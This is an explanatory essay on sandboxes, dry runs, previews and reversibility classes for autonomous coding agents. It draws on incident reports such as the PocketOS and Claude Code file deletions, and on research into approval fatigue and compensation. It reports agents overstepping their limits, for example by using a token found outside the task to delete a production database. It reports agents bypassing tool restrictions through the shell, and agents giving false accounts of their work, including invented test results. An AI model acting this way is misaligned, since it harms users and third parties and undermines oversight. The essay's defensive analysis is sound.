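# Sandboxes, dry runs and previews for autonomous agents

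## Agents, side effects and the cost of a mistake

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text in reply to text, with a second program that acts on some of that text by editing files, changing databases, running other programs or sending messages. Some of those actions will be wrong, and sandboxes, dry runs and previews are ways to find the errors before they affect anything of value. A sandbox is an environment that limits what an action can reach. A dry run is a mode in which a program reports the changes it would make without making them. A preview is the report of intended changes or messages that a person or agent inspects before the real action. Programmers relied on all three long before language models, but the need for them is greater with an agent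 that issues hundreds of commands in one session.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and ten went well. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, the eleventh job was to build a new test copy of the project, then make and check the repairs there without touching live data. The agent wrote a script to delete the old test copy, which held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders on the computer. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The safeguard did not cover junctions, so the script followed them into the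 live project and deleted what it found. It also wrecked the project's local history in Git, the program developers use to record versions of their code.

All of this rests on one person's post, which is no longer online, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has "allegedly" in its headline. The story is unconfirmed, but it is plausible because the mechanism is ordinary and the figures add up (7,332 intended deletions and 48,218 unintended ones make the 55,550 in the logs).

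A very similar mistake can do almost no harm. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, a message told him that the agent had deleted the final syllabus for the term and a year of class notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Dropbox still had everything. The options developer, by contrast, admitted to having no proper backup. Both agents deleted files their users needed, and the harm depended on whether a copy existed out of the agent's reach.

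### How an agent acts

A session with a coding agent begins when a user opens a project folder and types a task. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run a command, change a file, query a database or use an outside service. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's own coding agent, describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent.

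The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text, for example by changing a file, with all the privileges of the user who started it. The obvious time to test an action is therefore after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. Tools that read or search files are easy to control at that point, because the makers of the harness wrote them and can decide which files they may touch. The shell tool is much harder to control because it runs any command the model writes, including programs the makers don't know about.

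The calls leave behind state, which is everything stored that later actions depend on, such as files, database rows, running programs and settings. A side effect is any change an action makes outside the agent's own reasoning. Working out a sum has no side effect, but saving the answer over last year's accounts has a serious one. How serious a side effect is depends on which system it changes. Production is the live system that real users and data depend on, and a staging system is a separate one for trials. The options developer's test copy was a home-made staging system, but the 614 junctions meant it was not actually separate.

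### What 290 reports of lost and leaked files contain

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers host code and file bug reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrations of a working attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact). They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label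 all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Overwriting was the most common operation in the 207 incidents and exploits, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with stubs or cut files down to zero bytes. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

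In the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. The agent in the options case, which told its user at once that it had broken something, was therefore in the minority, and users can't count on an agent to report its own accidents.

Zhong and colleagues divided the causes among the model, the harness and the user. The counts overlap because many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports. In 130 of these, it had requested an action that did not match what the user wanted, occasionally because of a small slip. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell reads as the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit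 instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had lost the instruction from the model's working text when condensing a long session, so a better model would not have helped.

The harness was a cause in 218 reports. In 77 of them, agents that could not open a file with the built-in tool opened it through the shell. In 52, filters that checked the text of commands missed harmful ones. In 41, sandboxes blocked builds and tests but left the project's own files exposed. The user was a cause in 105 reports, in 80 of them because the user had set the harness to approve everything.

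These figures can't be treated as rates, because public reports are not a random sample of what agents do. People tend to report losses that are dramatic or permanent, and few report a deletion that one command reversed, so 40% probably overstates how often an agent's mistake is permanent. Unnoticed leaks have the opposite effect, because their victims cannot report them. The count for the harness also calls for caution, because 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not demonstrably hurt anyone, and most of those probably concern faulty guardrails. Zhong and colleagues conclude more modestly that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files, or reverse it afterwards. They built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

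### Why asking for approval is not enough

Most harnesses can stop before an action and ask the user to approve it. Even an attentive user may learn little from the prompt, because it shows the command, which often does not reveal the effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. Longer commands are no clearer. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it wrapped the edit in a small shell script with an error check and a search. The prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would let Codex use that command to edit other files in place without further approval.

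People who approve an agent's actions can also develop what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It is more concerning given that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but they evidently read them.

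Anthropic also has evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

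The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. But low stakes cannot easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

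Developers give more flattering accounts of their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

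Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly below the 67% among the others. Code review cannot replace action review, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents.

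In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an edit changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without examining them. The survey cannot establish whether reading diffs made developers more careful or whether careful developers were more likely to read them. Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives a person something concrete to check. A preview is meant to do the same for actions other than code edits.

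Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions on full automatic approval rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise rather than a loss of interest. This kind of supervision seems right for work that drifts slowly off course, but it is not much help against a script that finishes in 103 seconds.

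For the same study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, which may mean that few actions need guarding. The estimate is uncertain because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, some of the actions may have been simulations, and sampling individual calls gives extra weight to agents that make long runs of file edits. Even if the figure is accurate, it amounts to one call in 125, and a session can contain hundreds of calls.

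The figure also does not conflict with Zhong and colleagues' 40%, which covers only cases that had already gone wrong. Whether those cases were recoverable also depended on the circumstances. Deleted lecture notes can be restored if someone kept a copy, but an email cannot be recalled, wherever it was sent.

### The newsletter script

One short program can cause both sorts of damage. Suppose an organisation keeps the addresses of its 4,000 newsletter subscribers in a file. For each issue, a script deletes the addresses of people who have unsubscribed and then emails the issue to everyone left. This month 200 people have unsubscribed, so a correct run deletes 200 addresses and sends 3,800 emails.

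An agent has edited a script that removes unsubscribed people from a mailing list and emails a newsletter to the rest, and is about to run it. If the edit reversed the condition for removal, the script will delete the addresses of the 3,800 people who want the newsletter and email the 200 who asked not to receive it. A backup of the file would restore the deleted addresses, but the emails can't be recalled. The approval prompt would show `python3 send_newsletter.py` whether or not the script was correct.

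Four methods could test the script before it does any harm. A parse-only check reads the code for syntax errors without running it, so it would catch a missing bracket but miss the reversed condition. In a dry run, the script prints whom it would remove and whom it would mail, without changing or sending anything. With a temporary copy, the script prunes a duplicate of the subscriber file in a sandbox that cannot send mail, and anyone can then count the remaining entries. An outbox holds the finished messages until somebody releases or cancels them, which leaves time to notice that the recipient list has 200 names instead of 3,800.

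## Which actions can be undone

An agent's actions fall into four categories, depending on how far they can be undone. A read-only action, such as counting the addresses in the newsletter file, changes nothing. An exactly restorable action, such as deleting addresses from a file with a complete backup, can be fully reversed by restoring the old file. A compensable action has no exact reverse, but a second action can make up for it, as when the organisation refunds a subscriber it charged twice. An irreversible action, such as emailing the subscriber list to a stranger, can't be reversed or compensated for.

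### Five classes and three requirements

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this scale into five classes that a harness can look up before it runs a tool call. The added class, R3, covers actions that can be reversed only with outside help or an unknown amount of work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely |
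| R1, restorable | Writing the recorded earlier state back | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

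If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes measure reversibility, not severity, so an irreversible email may be harmless. A compensable payment can still ruin somebody before the refund arrives.

An action can be undone exactly only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the actor can restore that state with its existing permissions and without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An agent that removes its own access to a folder does not meet the permissions condition, even if a log records exactly what access it had.

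It is hard to record everything needed to undo an action. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60, so no program can recover the old value unless something saved it first. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write changes to an agent's harness, each with its own recovery procedure. Of 600 changes, 478 worked as intended, but 197 of those (41%) failed when the researchers tried to reverse them from a range of starting states. An automatic solver could reverse only 48 of the 197 when it could save and restore just settings, prompts, tools and routing, but 191 once it could also handle files, network connections and a few other parts of the harness.

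Undo commands can miss some of an agent's changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a log of file operations and a command that reverses the latest one. The log covers only operations made with the agent's own tools, so it would miss a file that the agent deleted through the shell. To cover more changes, OpenDev also records the project in a separate Git repository at each step that changes files.

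### Messages, payments and passwords

If an agent posts a message in a public channel and deletes it a minute later, the channel looks the same as before, but people may have read the message. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the posting as R4. They make an exception for incidental notifications. If editing a calendar entry automatically alerts the guests, for example, they class the edit by how recoverable the entry is. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would often choose a higher class.

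A refund function alone is not enough for R2, because a refund makes a mistaken payment compensable only if somebody knows in advance that it is available and what it will cost. Even then, the accounts show two payments where there should be none, and the payer may have missed a bill before the money came back.

Leaking a password is R4 because it is a disclosure. The owner can change the password so that the old one stops working, but this doesn't retrieve whatever an intruder has already copied. R4 is a strict rating for a password that the owner changes before anyone tries it, but an agent deciding whether to send the password can't know that this will happen.

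### When restoring a file destroys later work

Undoing an action can also cause a new loss. Suppose an agent wrongly edits one paragraph of a shared document, a colleague then improves another paragraph, and the agent restores its backup from before the edit. This removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three recovery policies on four small text files that differed in their characters and line endings. One policy put the saved copy back regardless of what had happened since. Another did so only if nobody had changed the file after the agent. The last used a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file in order to remove only the agent's edit. All four files gave the same results:

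| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

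If the harness could not save a copy before an edit, the edit became R4 and the harness withheld it. The outcomes follow almost directly from how the policies work, so four files are enough to demonstrate the problem but not to show how often it arises. The later edits also came one at a time, so the experiment did not test what happens when somebody types during recovery.

A merge can still miss errors that have spread. *Baseline* (2025), a proposal for recording the history of data as a series of operations, defines selective undo as producing the state that would exist if one operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is difficult when later operations depend on the mistaken one. If a colleague calculated a total from the agent's wrong figure, a text merge can remove the figure but leave the wrong total.

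### Undo commands in Git, databases and browsers

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six existing tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, in 16 situations with two sets of test text. In Git, a commit saves a version of the project, and a soft reset can move the project's history back by one commit without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything they measured.

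The undo command failed when the agent had committed during a pending merge, in which someone has begun to combine two lines of work but has not yet saved the result. The command restored the history, the files and the list of changes ready for the next commit, but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Anyone who then committed again would create an ordinary version, and Git would have no record that the two lines had been joined. The researchers had provisionally classed the commit tool as R1 because of this undo command.

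The same command had a worse result when another contributor had committed after the agent. It undoes the latest commit, whoever made it, so it removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file remained on disk.

In SQLite, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have passed. Undo worked better for changes to existing rows, where the harness saved the old value and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since. This preserved later edits to that row and to others.

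Whether an action can be undone can even depend on the program the agent is using. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. The browsers were set up differently, so the experiment doesn't prove that the browsers themselves caused the difference. It does show that knowing only that an action is "close tab" isn't enough to classify how reversible it is.

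### What a registry of 536 tools shows

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to assign draft reversibility classes to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 (21%) in R4, the class for tools whose changes are irreversible. Only 31 were in R1 and 18 in R2. By this count, more than half of the tools that change anything do so irreversibly. The classes are judgements about what each tool could do, not measurements of how often agents use the tools or what goes wrong.

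The protocol lets a tool's makers label it as read-only, destructive or able to reach the outside world. The researchers could translate these labels into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of them (24.5%) got a different class from the one in the registry. The labels gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the labels can't express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools differed. More worryingly, the labels would have let 20 tools run without approval where the registry required it, including ten that are irreversible according to the registry but labelled read-only by their makers. The comparison doesn't show which classification is right in any of these cases.

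No one has independently confirmed the registry either. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so it overrepresents the difficult cases. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%.

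Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. The registry listed 31 tools as exactly restorable, and the review kept only one of them in that class. Two people using the same definitions might well agree on which actions are harmless and which can't be undone, but a claim that an action can be exactly reversed seems to need a test.

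The classes also may not spare users many approval prompts. On 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, a version of the researchers' system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. But on 29 recorded attacks, the system would have paused at the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

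### Compensation before agents

Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another instead of erasing it, a method called compensation that they used long before programmers did. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) applied this rule to databases. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Once it commits, only another transaction, such as an extra payment to someone who was underpaid, can alter its effects. Gray classed actions such as dispensing cash as "real" actions, which no system can undo.

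A transaction that lasts for hours can hold up everyone else who needs the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed. For example, a program that books a flight and a hotel but then finds no rental car would cancel the hotel and the flight. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for programmers, recommends recording, as each step runs, how to undo it, and notes that the undo steps need not run in exact reverse order.

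An agent's session resembles a saga, since it is a series of separate actions whose effects are visible before the job is done. This is a weakness because other people may act on those effects. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a flight with 100 seats, of which 95 are taken. One customer reserves the last five, the system turns away another who wants three, and then the first customer cancels. Compensation brings the number of reserved seats back to 95, but without the first booking it would be 98, because the second customer would have got seats. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable for an airline, although the compensation has not erased all the effects of the first booking.

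### Using reversibility to guide an agent

Two systems use the distinction while an agent is working. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider what happens when users change their minds halfway through a task. They sort actions into idempotent (meaning read-only), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They argue that a better model or planner can't remove the need to compensate for an action that conflicts with the new request, or satisfy that request in full if the conflicting action was irreversible. Their proof follows directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on how good the classification is. They count an action as reversible only if it has an exact inverse, such as deleting a newly created file, but they don't consider whether anyone read the file first.

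They also tested a practical method on simulated tools. When a new request arrived, the agent went back to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with it and continued from there. The results averaged 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 from undoing everything possible and starting again. The agent threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart. An agent that knows which actions conflict can therefore keep most of its good work, at least when somebody has labelled the tools correctly in advance.

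In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for a way to undo or compensate for an action before allowing it. A person writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others, how confident they are in each relation, and how much a compensation would lose. Rebooking a cancelled flight, for example, counts as compensation because the new reservation has a different number. POLAR uses these relations to assemble a sequence of inverse actions and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The score for an exact inverse is the person's confidence in the relation. For a compensation, that confidence is multiplied by one minus the loss, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give 0.855. Irreversible steps score zero. The sequence receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

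The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task success improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 on the airline tasks, but one stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. POLAR most often blocked that model from returning a delivered item, which is a routine customer request.

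The search for inverses may not have helped at all. When the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses on the airline tasks, where none exist, it refused nearly every change. One model still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 under the full system, so the benefit may have come from stopping a weak model from acting. POLAR also never ran an inverse to check that it worked, and task success does not measure how much harm was prevented.

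The classifications disagree about how to classify a mistaken email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies an erroneous notification the same way. Kang and colleagues treat messages to outsiders as irreversible, as do Waghmare and Sufi. A correction can fix a wrong date but not a leaked salary, so treating such messages as irreversible is safer for an agent that can't reliably tell the two apart. The undo window in *Task-State Governance* does mark the effects that undoing won't reverse, which guards against false comfort.

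### Undoing an action and never exposing it

Korth and colleagues show that compensation is the same as ordinary undo if no other transaction has read the changes. The problems with the airline seats and the colleague's paragraph arose because somebody else saw the changed state or added to it. Gray avoided such problems by requiring that nobody else see the effects of an aborted transaction.

When an agent tries an action on a separate copy, the original stays intact and nobody has to restore it. If the agent removes the wrong 3,800 subscribers from a duplicate file, no outsider sees the mistake, and nobody can rely on the wrong list or add a new address to it before the agent throws it away. Recovery after a real action depends on having saved the right things, still having permission to put them back, and nobody having acted in the meantime.

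Many agents have no way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found some form of rollback in only 27. They judged that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

A copy protects the original only if the two are separate, which was not true of the options developer's test copy. Using a copy also can't recall an email the agent has sent, so a trial has to hold messages back. If a colleague edits the original during the trial, the conflict is easier to handle than one discovered during recovery, because the harness can compare the two versions before it writes to the original.

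## Why a test should risk only what the tester can afford to lose

A separate copy is useful because it limits what a failed trial can destroy. The general rule is that a test should risk only what the tester can afford to lose. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People run a test because they don't know how it will turn out.
2. They therefore have to count failure as a possible outcome.
3. The most a failed test can cost depends on what the test can reach, whatever the tester intends.
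4. The tester should therefore reduce that reach until the worst possible loss is bearable.

The rule allows some loss, so an agent can experiment on an original file if rewriting the file would take only ten minutes. The acceptable loss also depends on the tester, since deleting a database could disrupt a large company for a week but put a small one out of business.

### Faults that appear only in production

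A test is useful only if its result is uncertain, but an isolated test may resolve the wrong uncertainty. Some faults appear only in production, where a program has to handle strange data, heavy traffic and other programs that change the same records. A database change that takes a second on a test copy with 1,000 rows might block a live table of 50 million rows for an hour. Anyone who wants to know how the change behaves in production must eventually run it there.

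Even when there is good reason for a live test, it can be small. The newsletter script could run first on a list of ten staff members who subscribe. If its condition were reversed, the script would delete all ten and email nobody, and the staff would notice the missing newsletter before the script touched the other subscribers. Software companies do something similar, called a canary release, when they release a new version to a small share of users first. Such a test can still harm a few people, so it makes sense to run the isolated test first, where faults can be found before they affect any user.

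### Small risks and ruin

Very small risks may be worth taking even when the possible loss is terrible, as when people drive to work. A rule against every test that could conceivably end in disaster would forbid nearly all tests. But a risk that is small for one test may be large for a whole series. If each live test has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tests is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An agent could run that many tests in a day. If the failures share a cause, such as one wrong setting, the chance of at least one failure is lower, but several are likely to happen together.

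It is also hard to confirm that a risk is very small. A tester needs roughly 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, because a process that fails at that rate still has about a 5% chance of producing such a record. Few people have that many runs for one kind of action, and a new version of the model may make the record irrelevant.

A firm that loses $50 in 1% of its tests loses an average of 50 cents per test and can treat this as an ordinary expense. It can't treat a loss that would close it the same way, because it wouldn't survive to average that loss over later tests. If 100 firms each run one test with a 1% chance of ruin, 99 survive on average, and an insurer that covers them all can spread the losses among them. An uninsured firm that runs all 100 tests itself has only a 37% chance of surviving them, and if the twentieth test ruins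 it, it never gets the profits from the remaining 80.

A single one-in-a-million risk of ruin may still be worth taking for a large reward. But a tester who accepts a small chance of ruin should ask how often it will recur, and an agent's user will often not know.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses. The company's founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging system when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

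The agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent a single request that deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Crane placed the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date. Farrant (2026) wrote in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that Crane confirmed the recovery of the data on Monday, "two days after the incident". The message announcing the recovery appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) and is dated Monday 27 April, three days after the deletion.

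When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. The request is better evidence, because it contained a token and a volume identifier but nothing that limited it to staging. According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's system treated the request like one from any other authorised program, so it made no difference that the agent was supposed to be working in staging.

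Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Whether the agent was given access or found it may affect who was at fault, but it doesn't change the worst possible loss. An agent's reach includes every password and token it can find, even those its user has forgotten.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab wrote that customers could already limit a token to a single project or to one environment within it, but admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious. They agree that this token had far more authority than its job required. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume.

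Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane said that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He wrote that the customer had recovered all its data, but did not specify which copy Railway used.

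PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same type of request. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), an employee said that this earlier deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through Railway's website, but they could not reverse one made by a program. Anyone planning a test that month should have assumed that a mistaken request would destroy the data permanently.

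After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also began delaying the removal of backups. An agent can still make the same mistake, but its user now has two days to reverse it.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased months of work on a finished TV season.

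### When somebody else bears the loss

PocketOS ran the agent, but its customers suffered much of the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. The data was recovered on Monday, after the weekend's business had already been disrupted.

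Risking only what the tester can afford to lose is too weak a rule if it counts only the tester's losses. A rich company could easily pay compensation for losing somebody's medical records, but the patient might not be able to bear the loss. The limit should depend on what the people the test could affect can bear, particularly if nobody asked them. If the tester can't find out who those people are or what they would lose, that is a reason to test on something they don't depend on.

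### When a trial is worth its cost

Isolation takes time. Someone has to build the copy, keep it up to date and remove the passwords that lead back to production, and the agent has to wait for each trial to finish. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* that an action contains a harmful error, the loss *L* if the error reaches the real system, the share *d* of such errors that a trial catches, and the cost *c* of the trial.

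Without a trial, the expected loss, meaning the average over many similar actions, is *p* × *L*. With a trial, only the errors it misses do harm, so the total becomes *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus *c*. The trial pays for itself when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of an error that would cause a $50,000 loss, and a $5 trial catches 70% of such errors. The expected loss is $1,000 without the trial and $300 with it, so the trial saves $695 after its cost. With the other figures unchanged, it would still break even if the chance of error were one in 7,000, or if the possible loss were about $357.

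For minor actions, the objection about time is correct. If an action could lose at most $100, the same trial would save an average of $1.40 and cost $5, so the agent should act without it. A sandbox that takes $800 of an engineer's time to build isn't worth building for just one of the $50,000 actions, but it is if it will be reused for a second. Not every test needs complete isolation. Removing one token or blocking outgoing email may be enough to make the worst loss bearable, and is usually much quicker than copying a whole system.

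The formula assumes that the errors a trial catches would cost as much as the ones it misses, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the 70% of errors that the trial catches would cost $1,000 each and the rest about $164,000 each. The average loss is still $50,000, but the trial now saves only $14 per action instead of $700. A trial on a small copy could easily have this weakness if the most expensive errors come from the live system's size or its connections to other systems.

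Another assumption is that the trial is harmless. If it has a chance *q* of causing the full loss, its expected loss is *c* + *q* × *L*. In the example, a trial with a 1.4% chance of destroying the real database would be slightly worse than no trial. A trial on a staging system that shares a token with production may carry this risk without anyone knowing.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the tester ignores other people's losses. A tester who would bear only a tenth of the $50,000 loss would value the trial at $70 and might reject one that cost $100, even though it would save $700 in total.

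Finally, a trial can be well worth its cost and still leave too much risk. In the example, the trial reduces the chance of a $50,000 loss from 2% to 0.6% per action. Over 100 independent actions, the chance of at least one such loss falls from 87% to 45%. A company that could absorb the loss should be pleased with this reduction, but 45% is still too high for a company that the loss would bankrupt. That company could look for a trial that catches more errors, but a backup out of the agent's reach would probably help more, because any trial will miss some errors and the backup reduces the loss from them.

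### When cheap trials lead to more risk

People who have a safety check may attempt things they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a team takes ten risky actions a week without trials, with an expected weekly loss of $10,000. Trials reduce that loss to $3,000. But if the team feels safer and takes 34 such actions a week, the expected loss rises to $10,200, before counting the cost of the trials.

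If a trial catches a fraction *d* of errors, total expected loss still rises when the number of risky actions grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *d*). That factor is about 3.3 for a trial that catches 70% of errors, 10 for one that catches 90%, and 2 for one that catches half. Expected loss can also rise if the team attempts the same number of actions but chooses more dangerous ones. If the chance of error per action rises above 6.7%, the benefit of the trial is gone.

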